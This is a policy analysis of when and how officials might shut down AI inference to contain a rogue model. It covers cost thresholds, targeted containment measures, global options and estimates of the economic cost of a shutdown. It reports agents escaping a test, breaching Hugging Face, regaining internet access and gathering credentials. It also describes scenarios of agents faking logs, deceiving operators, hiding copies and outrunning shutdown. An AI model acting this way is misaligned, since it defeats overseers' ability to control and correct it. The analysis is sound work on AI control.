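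Officials would have public support for a shutdown after an attack with an obvious cause, but by then it may be too late for a shutdown to do much good, because the model may have spread to computers outside the data centers. In the $10 trillion example, if a shutdown could avert only 1% of the remaining harm, it would avert $100 billion, the same amount it costs. The threshold would then be 100%, meaning that the shutdown would only break even if the harm were otherwise certain.

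### Missing evidence and authority

OpenAI's delays in June and September 2026 fit the view that cost is a secondary obstacle, since the first came from misjudged evidence and the second from a failed automatic stop. Government officials also face unclear authority. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn that lawmakers want kill switches though it is unclear who could use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. If a governor's lawyers can't agree on who may close a data center, the order will stall even if closing it costs nothing.

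The July record fits this case less well. OpenAI took five days to stop the research model after linking its models to the breach, although it had strong evidence and full authority over the model. Its staff may have thought that blocking network access was enough, or the value of the research may have contributed to the delay.

These cases also can't show what officials would do with good evidence and clear powers. Stopping the models was cheap, so the cases barely tested whether cost deters officials. Better monitoring and a clear statute might lead to prompt shutdowns, or they might reveal how much cost deters officials. Cost may also be partly why the powers are unclear, since businesses that depend on AI have reason to oppose a law that lets a governor shut it down.

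### A threat that nobody can see

The best reply to the case for action is that a rogue model might do nothing conspicuous, like the agent with the false logs in Colgan and colleagues' scenario. Suppose analysts notice odd traffic and tell a governor that there is a 10% chance of such an agent. Nobody has been hurt, so public opinion hasn't shifted. If the governor waits and the agent turns out to be real, the decision to wait will seem defensible because the estimated chance was only 10%. Nobody can promise that a shutdown would be short either, because nobody knows where the copies are.

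Cost matters most when the threat is hidden and officials are unsure of it. After an attack that leaves them 90% sure, officials in the $10 trillion example should order a shutdown whether it costs $100 billion or $1 trillion, provided it would still avert half the harm. If they are only 10% sure, they should order it at $100 billion but not at $1 trillion. A governor who inflates the cost for political reasons could easily refuse even at $100 billion. An early order may also do the most good against a hidden threat, because the model might not yet have left the data centers.

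## The case for narrower measures, and the conditions under which they fail

A governor who is only 10% sure that a rogue model is running may have options between closing data centers and doing nothing. The company serving the model could suspend one account, or a data center could disconnect one group of machines, while the investigation continues. If either step stops the model, nobody has to order a broad shutdown or bear its cost.

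In a November 2026 analysis for Georgetown University, Feldgoise and colleagues say officials should look for the least disruptive measure, or combination of measures, that will halt an AI incident. They point out that refineries and chemical plants already have emergency systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. For AI, the right measure depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the company can restrict the criminal's access or block the harness, the software that lets the model use tools. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require several broader measures and much more coordination, and Feldgoise and colleagues accept that a more disruptive shutdown may then be justified.

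Narrow measures can also start sooner because fewer people have to approve them. In Gruetzemacher's plan for loss-of-control incidents, each more severe step needs authorization from a higher level. An engineer can suspend an account at any hour, but only national leaders could order a national network shutdown. He thinks companies and governments could install some automatic measures now with little political difficulty, because they resemble the rules that halt stock trading when prices collapse and the systems that shut down nuclear reactors.

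### What six targeted measures require

| Measure | What it stops | What keeps running | Who must cooperate | What they must know first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account | Requests from that account | The model, for everyone else | The company serving the model | Which account is responsible |
| Revoke credentials | Access to the systems that those keys open | The model itself, and users with other keys | Whoever issued each key | Every key the model holds |
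| Throttle | Requests above a set rate | Everything, but more slowly | The company serving the model | Roughly where the unusual activity is |
| Withdraw one model | All use of that model on the developer's systems | Other models | The developer, and any cloud provider serving the model | Which model it is, and whether copies run elsewhere |
| Isolate a group of chips | The outside contacts of everything on those chips | The rest of the building | The cloud provider or data center operator | Which machines are running the model now |
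| Disconnect one facility | The outside contacts of everything in the building | Other facilities | The data center operator | Which building it is, and whether the model has left |

A major advantage of revoking credentials is that the victim of an attack can do it without knowing who the attacker is. Hugging Face did this before anyone had connected the agents that attacked it to OpenAI. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials its agents had used and heard that this had already happened. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face also closed both routes by which the agents had run code, rebuilt the affected machines, and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets.

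OpenAI's own attempt went worse. By July 8, it had rebuilt its package server, revoked the agents' credentials and tightened access, but that same day the agents regained internet access through the rebuilt server and set up a new message board on it. Two days later, one of them shared 14 working Hugging Face credentials that it had found exposed online. OpenAI could not revoke these because Hugging Face had issued them. Axios reports that the agents could also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's internal systems, including credentials belonging to a security monitoring tool. Revocation is fully effective only if the list of credentials is complete, and in this case the list kept growing.

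Throttling requires the least knowledge, so a company can use it while still trying to find out which account or model is responsible. It works well against harm that grows with the number of requests, such as thousands of attempted break-ins, but does little about a single destructive command. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced on July 23, would require large developers to be able to throttle their models.

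To withdraw a model, the developer has to know which one. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), a bulletin from Thailand's computer emergency team, names both GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased research model among the models that escaped. If OpenAI had halted only one of them at the start, agents running on the other could have continued.

Isolating chips is difficult because routing software spreads a model's requests across many copies on different machines and may start a new copy when one disappears. If the cloud provider disconnects a group of chips without also changing the routing, the model may resume on another group. The provider can cut either the machines' network links or their power. Cutting the network links leaves the model running but unable to reach anyone, and investigators can then examine the machines' memory.

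Disconnecting a facility can involve a company that has nothing to do with the model. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic rents the Colossus 1 data center from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic can stop its own models there, but an order to disconnect the building would have to go to SpaceX. The rent comes to about $42 million a day. Customers could lose far more, but even if they lost ten times the rent, a day's closure would cost less than half a billion dollars. Closing one very large facility for a day might therefore cost far less than the $100 billion shutdown in the earlier example, provided the building doesn't also run hospital records or emergency services.

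### Starting narrow

In that example, a rogue model would do $10 trillion of harm, and the suspicion has a 10% chance of being right. A broad shutdown would cost $100 billion and avert half the harm, so ordering it at once is worth an expected $400 billion compared with doing nothing.

Suppose the company instead takes a targeted measure that costs $1 billion and keeps the model from spreading for a day, by which time investigators will have settled the question. The share of harm that a broad shutdown would avert, *r*, stays at 0.5. If the suspicion is wrong, society has lost $1 billion. If it is right, officials order the broad shutdown a day late but with nothing lost. With *c* for the cost of the targeted measure, this plan is worth

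*p*(*rL* − *C*) − *c*

which is 10% of $4.9 trillion, minus $1 billion, or $489 billion. That is $89 billion more than acting broadly at once. It is worth still more if the targeted measure turns out to be enough and officials never need the broad one.

If the narrow measure fails and *r* falls to 0.3 during the day, the plan is worth only $289 billion, and officials would have done better to order the broad shutdown immediately. Starting with the narrow measure is the better choice as long as the chance of such a failure is below about 45%.

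That calculation assumes that nobody notices the failure until the day is over. If staff see an agent working around a suspension, which an ordinary program would not do, officials could order the broad shutdown the same morning. If *r* had fallen only to 0.48 by then, the plan would still be worth $469 billion. A targeted measure can thus test the suspicion, but only if someone is watching the result. OpenAI's measures of early July failed unnoticed for eleven days.

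A targeted measure that holds also solves the problem of the investigators who promise an answer every evening. If it costs $1 billion a day and keeps *r* at 0.5, officials can wait up to 90 days for an answer and be no worse off than if they had acted broadly at the start. False alarms also become affordable, since 52 targeted measures a year cost $52 billion, compared with $5.2 trillion for 52 broad shutdowns.

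The case for narrow measures is weaker when an AI system resists them. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents, which end when people break the connection that caused them, from incidents in which an AI system deliberately works against its human controllers and adapts to what they do. Trying one narrow measure at a time gives such a system a chance to prepare for the next, so it would be better to suspend the account, revoke the credentials and isolate the machines together. Taking three $1 billion measures at once would reduce the value of the plan only from $489 billion to $487 billion, so there is little financial reason to take them one by one.

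A narrow measure can also become an excuse for avoiding a broader one. A governor who dreads closing data centers will be glad to announce that a company has suspended an account, and the announcement may end the pressure to do more even if the suspension did not work.

### How targeting fails

Officials can't isolate the right machines if nobody knows where the model is running. *AI agents are joyriding through production environments* (Wagner, 2026) reports on a survey by the security company Palo Alto Networks, which found that businesses let AI agents change their code and live systems but can't trace those agents or stop them quickly. Palo Alto Networks sells products for this problem, so it has an interest in alarming results. But the businesses had installed these agents themselves, and a rogue agent is unlikely to be easier to find. OpenAI also didn't know at first how far its own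 agents had gone. By the end of July, ThaiCERT was relaying news that the incident had affected more outside organizations and services than OpenAI had initially reported.

A developer can withdraw a model only from computers it controls. Colgan and colleagues give this as the main reason a model-level shutdown might fail, because copies may already be running on someone else's machines. A customer might have licensed the weights, or a thief might have taken them. If the developer published the weights, copies may be running elsewhere from the day of release, and withdrawing the model from the developer's own service does not affect them.

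The operator of a data center may also refuse to disconnect it, be unreachable, or have lost control of its own systems. A court order can overcome a refusal, but it takes time. Cutting a building's network connections from outside requires the help of many private companies, and a single missed connection could defeat the attempt. Colgan and colleagues think the legal powers to compel those companies are unsuitable, untested, or both.

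Finally, the measure may be too slow. Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that can't quickly set themselves up again elsewhere. They concede that some agents apparently can, and that shutting an agent down is unlikely to work if it can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable system could cause several of these failures at once by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people who would otherwise stop it. Treating the failures as independent would therefore understate the risk that they happen together. If four safeguards each had a 10% chance of failing independently, all four would fail together once in 10,000 incidents. In the worst case, where whatever defeats one safeguard defeats them all, that chance is close to 10%.

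### An agent on leased computers

Colgan and colleagues' scenario, in which an agent breaks into several hundred organizations, shows how these failures can combine without any extraordinary intelligence. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model whose weights are not public, adapts it for commercial cyber operations, and runs it on leased machines in a colocation building. The license restricts what the firm may build and sell but gives the model's original developer no control over the adapted model or the machines, so the developer can't withdraw the agent when it begins breaking into hospitals and utilities.

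Revoking credentials doesn't work either. The agent has created new ones for itself under the firm's verified billing relationship, and nobody has a complete list. It collects payments labeled as consulting fees from its victims, and it adapts faster than the people trying to keep it out. The firm could switch off its own agent at any time but sees no reason to, because the logs it sees are false.

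The one narrow measure left is for the colocation operator to disconnect the firm's leased machines and leave its other tenants alone. This needs no new technology, but someone must trace the attacks to those machines and persuade the operator to cut off a paying customer who sincerely insists that nothing is wrong. If the operator worries about breaching its contract, it may ask for a court order. If it can't tell which machines belong to the agent, it can only shut down the whole building, which would also take the hospital records stored in the next room offline.

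Stopping the agent also wouldn't repair the damage. Each of the few hundred organizations would still have to find and remove whatever access the agent had created, and some would probably take their own systems offline to do it. A hospital could therefore face a small shutdown even if officials chose the narrowest measure.

To apply the action threshold, suppose the agent would do $20 billion of harm if nobody stopped it, and that each of the following measures would avert half of that. All the costs are invented.

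| Measure | Cost | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the firm's machines | $5 million | 0.05% |
| Close the building | $500 million | 5% |
| Broad shutdown | $100 billion | 1,000% |

In a case like this, a governor is right to refuse a broad shutdown because of its economic cost, even if officials are certain. But if the operator won't act and the courts are slow, officials may have no worthwhile measure left to order. Better records of who leases which machines and a faster way to compel an operator to act would help far more than greater political courage.

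### Beyond a single data center

Gruetzemacher sorts the ways of containing an AI system into three classes by how much critical infrastructure they disrupt. Against a hostile system, he favors deliberate steps that stay in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone. For accidents, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to supervise, he favors automatic circuit breakers that are easy to reset.

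| Class | Extent of disruption | Against a hostile system | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data center | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI | Automatic kill switches, confined environments, human approval of decisions |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, separation of national networks, emergency control of computing power |
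| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Shutting down power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in many countries, cutting of cross-border links |

All six targeted measures are in Class 0, while a broad inference shutdown covering several data centers or a cloud region would be in Class 1.

Gruetzemacher doubts that a graduated response can widen a little at a time, as it ideally would, from one data center to two and then to five. An incident that has outgrown one data center probably involves a system with many copies or many cooperating agents, so closing two or three more is unlikely to be enough. He expects a sudden jump from one facility to far wider restrictions, which would leave officials without moderate options once the mild ones had failed.

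This argument concerns a model that has spread. If a single copy is running in one of four data centers and officials don't know which, they might want to close all four. In that case a moderate measure does exist, and better information could narrow it further within hours.

Class 1 measures work only if the AI system depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach. Gruetzemacher describes a short period when a capable system has escaped its operators but still relies on identifiable computers and networks. Officials who act during that period may need only to disconnect a few machines. Later, they may face what he calls a swarm, a population of fairly unsophisticated agents on cloud servers and personal devices, which is hard to eradicate because the agents are so numerous.

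The restrictions also have to last. If officials lift them before removing the threat, Gruetzemacher warns, they will be roughly back where they started. Copies could remain dormant on unchecked devices and resume when the network comes back. He suggests first restarting systems in a diagnostic "safe mode". The surest method is to leave some restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the affected equipment, which he thinks governments are unlikely to do unless the damage comes close to threatening human survival. At $100 billion a week, a ten-week shutdown would cost $1 trillion, the level at which the threshold is 20%.

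Because Class 2 measures would themselves be catastrophic, Gruetzemacher would require extremely reliable verification and approval at the highest political level, but admits that such verification may not be available quickly.

### Options with global reach

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) examined three options that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. He assumed an imminent threat to the government and to human well-being on a vast scale, so that leaders would accept a great deal of damage. Even so, he found no option that was likely to be reliable.

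The most violent option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, which would send electromagnetic pulses through electronic equipment below. Each pulse is strong only over a fairly small area. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Nobody knows how much equipment this would destroy, because walls weaken the pulse considerably and large data centers may be especially well shielded. The electrical grid is more exposed, so an attack could cripple the power supply while leaving many of the targeted computers intact. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the attack for a first strike and retaliate.

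Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies of an AI to spread and coordinate. It would also disrupt finance, public safety, traffic control and the control systems of other infrastructure. Vermeer considered three approaches:

- Large network companies could stop announcing the routes that carry traffic between networks. Washington would need control of nearly all of these companies at once, and most are probably based abroad.
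- The organizations that run the internet's central address directory could switch it off. Nine of the twelve are based in the United States, which makes this the more practical approach, but stored copies would keep most addresses working for about a day. A capable AI might not need the directory at all.
- Workers could physically disconnect the places where networks meet and the cables between continents. There are more than 1,000 such meeting places and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Vermeer thinks a complete physical disconnection is impossible in any useful amount of time.

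None of this would remove the AI from the computers it already occupied. People would have to do that separately and organize the work without the internet.

The remaining option is to fight the rogue AI with other software. Vermeer describes "digital vermin," programs that would multiply and use up the computing power the AI needs, and "hunter/killer" AI that would find and delete it. He considers these tools more likely to work than the other options, but they are highly speculative, and a tool powerful enough to win might itself escape control. A hunter/killer system could have an advantage if it ran on whole data centers while the rogue AI scavenged for computing power. A broad inference shutdown would remove that advantage, so a government that hoped to use such a system would have to keep some of its data centers running.

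Vermeer's paper deliberately leaves out local measures, so it doesn't show that they would fail. He writes that cutting power to a cluster of data centers or a region would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse when officials can identify specific targets and don't need a global effect. He also expects advance planning with other countries to make coordinated local and national responses possible. His global options are therefore poor substitutes for targeting, and officials shouldn't count on them as a last resort.

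A broad shutdown also failed in one simulation. *Could a Single Rogue AI Destroy Humanity?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an exercise in Washington in which an AI went conspicuously rogue and the players shut it down internationally, unplugging every server. This took a few months, and by then a copy was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. The players largely agreed that it would probably outmaneuver everyone. The exercise is weak evidence about real systems because it reflects its players' beliefs about what a superintelligent AI could do, but it illustrates how a shutdown order can be both enormously expensive and too late.

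### How likely targeting is to fail

When targeted measures fail, officials again face the cost of a broad shutdown, but a broader order helps with only some of the failures. If officials know that the model is in one of four data centers, closing all four makes up for the missing information. If copies may be running elsewhere, the closures cost the same but are less likely to work. In the $10 trillion example, suppose a broad shutdown averts half the harm if it reaches every copy and none otherwise. An even chance of reaching them all raises the threshold from 2% to 4%, and a one-in-ten chance raises it to 20%. Cost is therefore the decisive obstacle mainly when officials know roughly, but not exactly, where the model is.

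Targeted measures have a reasonable record when the model runs on its developer's own machines. OpenAI ended both the July and the September incidents without closing a data center, although its first measures failed each time. Conditions were favorable in both cases because OpenAI controlled the model, the machines and the credentials of its own staff. The record also includes only incidents that somebody detected, so any agent that has evaded every measure so far is missing from it.

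Narrower measures are less likely to work when a customer runs the model on leased machines, because the people who understand the model, those who can switch it off and those who notice the harm may work for different companies. They are least likely to work on a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw it and a copy on private hardware may have no account to suspend. Officials would have to find the machines causing the harm among many others running the same model harmlessly.

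There have been too few incidents to quantify how often targeted measures work. They will probably stop most incidents that begin inside a developer's own systems, sometimes on the second or third attempt, and fail much more often once a model runs on machines that its developer doesn't control. They are still worth trying first in many of the harder cases, since in the worked example they need only a slightly better than even chance of working. But the incidents in which they fail are likely to be disproportionately dangerous, because a system that can copy itself, hide or mislead its operators is more capable than one that stops when someone suspends its account.

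## How much work and public service depends on AI inference

No published study appears to estimate what a general shutdown of AI inference would cost. The closest is an Al Habtoor Research Centre essay about a hypothetical day when all AI systems stop working. It describes banks exposed to fraud, customers unable to make essential payments and stock markets losing trillions of dollars, but it doesn't estimate what the lost services are worth. Anyone who wants an estimate has to build it from the available figures on what customers pay for AI, how much working time it saves, and how much money people would want for giving it up.

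Surveys of ordinary computer failures are a poor guide to the cost of an AI shutdown, because a company that loses its AI model usually keeps its email, databases and cash registers. In a 2024 survey by the research firm ITIC, more than 90% of mid-size and large enterprises put the cost of an hour's downtime above $300,000. If 10,000 companies each lost $300,000 an hour for eight hours a day, the total would be $24 billion a day. *Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises* (2026), which collects several of these surveys, notes that none of them includes a model linking the withdrawal of a particular component to the resulting losses.

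### What customers pay

The simplest figure comes from AI companies' sales. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026, or about $0.27 billion a day. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate of $175 billion a year for the whole generative AI industry in June and says the total is approaching $200 billion. That is roughly $0.5 billion a day worldwide.

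Revenue is a rough lower bound on the value of the service, because people rarely keep paying for something worth less to them than its price. The bound isn't strict because companies are still experimenting, and some of what they buy is probably useless. The combined total for Anthropic and OpenAI also mixes accounting methods, because when customers buy through a cloud platform, Anthropic books the full price and OpenAI books only its own share.

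A larger problem is that AI companies' revenue leaves out much of the value people get from AI. People who use free chatbots pay nothing. *AI Dark Output*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the example of a simple legal document that AI drafts instead of a lawyer. The client gets much the same document, but the lawyer's fee disappears from the statistics. In a shutdown the client would have to pay a lawyer the old price again, so the loss would be closer to that fee than to the few cents the AI cost. SemiAnalysis also describes work that nobody did before AI because it was too expensive. No manual procedure exists for that work, though people got by without it until recently.

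Revenue from generative AI also leaves out older kinds of inference that companies run for themselves. The Al Habtoor essay mentions fraud detection at banks, content moderation and Amazon's supply chain. Some of these models are small enough to run on ordinary processors, and others share chips with chatbots. Officials ordering a stop to "AI inference" would need to specify whether the order covers these older systems, and that decision could affect the economy more than whether any chatbot is shut down.

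Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, give a broader estimate for the United States that combines inference, research and training. Import AI's *AI oversight is difficult* quotes their preliminary total for 2025 as about $250 billion, or $0.68 billion a day, but an inference shutdown would leave some of the training running. Their growth rates may be more useful than the total. They estimate that spending on AI computing grew by more than 140% in 2025, while quality-adjusted output grew by more than 2,000%. Because prices fall so quickly, customers can come to rely on far more AI without spending much more on it, and revenue will then understate how fast dependence is growing.

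### The value of saved time

Reliance on AI can be measured by how much longer the same work would take without it, rather than by what AI costs. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a quarterly series by Bick, Blandin and Deming, uses an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. Respondents who used generative AI for work in the previous week say how many more hours the same work would have taken without it, and those who didn't use it are counted as saving no time. The calculation also needs the number of people at work, their hours and their pay, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes in *The Employment Situation* (2026) and *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026).

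| Input | Latest value |
|---|---|
| Employed people | 163.6 million (October 2026) |
| Average workweek, private payrolls | 34.4 hours (October 2026) |
| Share of all work hours that generative AI saves | 2.17% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Average hourly pay, private payrolls | $38.00 (October 2026) |
| Average employer cost per hour, with benefits | $49.46 (June 2026) |

On these figures, Americans work about 5.6 billion hours a week, and the time saved is 2.17% of that, or 122 million hours. That time is worth $4.6 billion a week at $38.00 an hour, or $6.0 billion at $49.46. Losing it would cost between $0.9 billion and $1.2 billion a day over a five-day working week.

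The inputs don't match perfectly, because the employment count includes teenagers and people over 64, who are outside the AI survey, and the workweek describes private-sector jobs only. Using average pay introduces a more serious bias. The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that among people who have used AI at work, 75% of those with a bachelor's degree had used it in the previous week, compared with 59% of those with no education beyond high school. People with degrees also earn more, so the average hour saved is probably worth more than the average hour worked. If it is worth 50% more, the daily figure rises to between $1.4 billion and $1.8 billion.

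The Census Bureau's March 2026 survey also provides a check on the 2.17% figure. It found that 55% of workers had used AI on the job and that 70% of those had done so in the previous week, or 38.5% of all workers. Of those recent users, 25% said AI had saved them less than an hour, 31% one to two hours, 15% three to four hours and 15% more than four. Another 10% had saved no time, and 3% had needed extra time. Taking the midpoint of each range, five hours for the top group and a loss of one hour for the last gives an average saving of about 1.8 hours per user. Spread over all workers, that is 2.05% of a 34.4-hour week, close to the other survey's figure.

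The result depends on the assumption that the top group saves five hours a week. A programmer who runs several coding agents may save twenty hours a week and still tick "more than four." If the top group saves eight hours on average, the share rises to 2.6%, and the value at average pay rises from about $0.9 billion a day to $1.1 billion. The two surveys used nearly the same question, so their agreement doesn't show that people can judge how long a task would have taken by hand.

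The economic cost of a shutdown also depends on how people use the time AI saves them. Marginal Revolution's *AI and time allocation* (2025) discusses whether forty minutes saved each day would go into more work, and whether wages measure the value of that time well. If a clerk uses AI to finish early and spends the rest of the afternoon chatting, a shutdown would reduce the clerk's leisure but not the employer's output. Valuing the lost time at the clerk's wage would then overstate the lost output.

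The calculation could also be much too low, because it assumes that people can still do the work without AI, only more slowly. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that workers use generative AI during 6.3% of all work hours. Without AI, the tasks they do in that time would take 8.5% of work hours, about a third longer. In the extreme case where all those tasks stopped and nobody found anything else to do, the loss would be between $3.6 billion and $4.7 billion per working day. Some work is becoming harder to do without AI. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* found that people use 66% of AI outputs as they are or with only minor revisions, and workers who mostly approve drafts may be slow to write their own.

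### The price of going without

Economists value a free service by asking people how much money they would accept to give it up for a while, ideally with a real chance that the researchers will pay them and cut off their access. This method can capture the value of free chatbots, private uses and convenience that doesn't show up as saved working time. Use outside work is common enough to matter. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* reports that 62% of American adults under 65 used generative AI in May 2026, up from 45% in August 2024.

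About 200 million Americans are in that age range, so roughly 124 million of them use AI. If each would want $1 to go without it for a day, the loss would be $0.12 billion, and at $5 it would be $0.62 billion. These prices are invented, and real answers would differ greatly between someone who asks for recipes and someone who runs a business with AI. Part of this value also overlaps with time saved at work, so adding the two results would count that part twice.

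Even a careful survey of this kind would measure something slightly different from the cost of a general shutdown, because respondents would say how much money they'd want for giving up AI while everyone else keeps it. A freelance translator might want a lot, since rivals would take her clients. If all translators lost AI at once, she would work more slowly but keep her place in the market. Other people would lose more in a general shutdown, because they couldn't switch to another provider or borrow a colleague's account. The survey would also miss harm to people who rely on someone else's use of AI, such as a patient whose discharge letter arrives late because a hospital's model is off.

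### A range for one day

| Method | Coverage | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic revenue | World, per calendar day | $0.27 billion |
| All generative AI revenue | World, per calendar day | About $0.5 billion |
| Working time saved | United States, per working day | $0.9–1.2 billion |
| All AI-assisted work stops | United States, per working day | $3.6–4.7 billion |

A reasonable central estimate of the loss to the United States is about $1 billion per working day, though it could easily be too high or too low by a factor of several. If people can postpone 60% of the work and catching up costs a fifth of its value, as in the earlier example, the estimate falls to between $0.5 billion and $0.6 billion. A shutdown from Friday evening to Sunday night would interrupt relatively little paid work.

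At $1 billion per working day, losses from an AI shutdown would take twenty weeks to reach the $100 billion used in the earlier worked example. A one-week shutdown would cost about $5 billion, which lowers the action threshold in that example from 2% to 0.1%. Even if all AI-assisted work stopped, a week would cost at most about $24 billion on these figures, and the threshold would be about 0.5%. It would therefore be hard to call a short shutdown of generative AI alone unaffordable in the face of a large threat. The $100 billion figure is more plausible if the shutdown lasts for months or also takes ordinary websites, databases and government systems offline, since none of these methods includes the cost of those wider outages.

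The estimate will also soon be out of date. The share of working time saved rose from 1.41% in late 2024 to 2.17% in the spring of 2026, though it barely changed in the last quarter of that period. The two companies' combined revenue has grown much faster, from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to You and Bye. Much of the increase came from coding agents, which can work unsupervised for hours. Workers may not count the agents' work as time saved, because they would never have started those tasks by hand.

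### Which businesses use it

An average can hide a few businesses that a shutdown would seriously harm. Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a large sample of American businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Census Bureau, 2026) gives the results by sector. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the same survey by the consultant Kent Applied, has a later figure for health care. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts use by firm size.

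| US businesses | Share using AI | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Information sector | 39.7% | Survey ending May 3, 2026 |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | Same |
| Retail trade | About 14% | Same |
| All businesses | 19.8% | Same |
| Health care and social assistance | 27.6% | September 21 to October 4, 2026 |
| All businesses | 24.6% | Same |
| 250 or more employees | 40.7% | Average of six surveys to October 2026 |
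| 20 to 49 employees | 23.8% | Same |

These percentages are lower than those from surveys of workers because a corner shop counts as much as a large bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of individuals in which about 41% used generative AI for work. Workers may also use chatbots without the owner knowing about it or considering it part of the business.

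Using AI once in two weeks doesn't mean depending on it. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* reported that in late 2024, people in computer and mathematical occupations used generative AI during nearly 12% of their working hours and saved 2.5% of their time. People in personal services used it during 1.3% of their hours and saved 0.4% of their time. A shutdown would therefore have disrupted software companies much more than hairdressers, and the spread of coding agents has probably widened the gap since.

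Adoption is also uneven within occupations. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call it "widespread but shallow" because in most occupations that use generative AI, fewer than half of the workers have adopted it. This would make a shutdown easier to manage, since in a typical office someone still does the same job without AI and could show the others how.

### Evidence that the gains are still small

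Executives report much smaller effects than the time savings suggest. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

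Employment figures are consistent with this. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, cites a Census Bureau question about whether AI had changed a business's total employment in the last six months. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% of businesses reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. This matters in a shutdown because a business that hasn't cut staff probably still employs people who did the work before AI. But its total could also stay the same while the staff changed. A company that replaced ten clerks with ten salespeople would report no change, but it would have no clerks to do the work if AI were shut down.

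Several explanations could reconcile these answers with a 2.2% saving in time. Workers may spend the saved minutes on breaks or on work that adds little. Executives may also fail to notice a productivity gain of 2% spread over three years, especially if wages, prices and customers changed at the same time. A shutdown would cost less than the time-saved method implies if the saved minutes add little output, but the estimate wouldn't change if executives just don't notice the gain.

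Both surveys were also finished by early 2026, before most of the growth in AI revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025 and, according to You and Bye, reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Todd wrote in October that there had still been no large effect on national output or employment, so the general picture had apparently held. A skeptic should be more careful with evidence from adoption trends. In September 2025 the asset manager Apollo Global Management published a chart that appeared to show AI use falling among large companies. Willison updated it with data published in October 2026, and use was rising steadily among firms of every size. (The Census Bureau had broadened its question in between, so the old and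 new lines don't join up.)

### When one provider fails

An outage at an AI company is a small, accidental inference shutdown, so records of what customers did during outages would be better evidence than any survey of their opinions. An official would want to know whether customers waited, switched services or went back to doing the work by hand. The engineering research isn't designed to collect this information. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 high-severity incidents at a cloud inference service into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the models, and operations. It examines which failures are most common, which repairs work and how the incidents change over time. It mentions that an incident can disrupt thousands of requests and lead to lost revenue, extra support costs and reputational damage, but those are mainly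 the provider's losses.

Some users can switch models without noticing. *TokenBank* (2026), a proposal for financial contracts on AI services, describes software that repeats a failed request or sends it to another model. Switching works less well for AI than for electricity, because models differ in ability, speed, price and reliability. A prompt that works perfectly with one model may work poorly with another. *TokenBank* adds that existing systems don't settle who should bear the loss when a request fails permanently, so a business with no backup may have no claim against anybody.

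Spare capacity sets another limit. According to You and Bye's figures, Anthropic takes in about a third of the industry's revenue, though its accounting makes the share look larger than it is. If all its models stopped and its customers went elsewhere, the remaining companies would need to serve about 50% more demand than before. They would have to slow their service, raise prices or turn people away, so stopping one popular provider could also harm the customers of all the others.

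Losses during ordinary outages are likely to understate the daily cost of a broad shutdown, perhaps badly. Customers in an outage expect the service back within hours, and most alternatives still work. A broad shutdown removes those alternatives, and nobody can say when it will end. A useful study would compare the hourly output of software teams that rely on the failed provider with that of similar teams using another one, then check how much of the missing work was made up the next day. If it covered several outages of different lengths, it could also show whether the loss per hour grows as an interruption continues.

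### Public services that slow down and public services that stop

Pay is a poor measure of what a public service is worth. An hour of a state or local government worker's time costs $66.45, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so under the time-saved method, saving a benefits clerk an hour with AI is worth $66.45. But if losing that hour delays a family's rent money by two weeks, the harm may be far greater.

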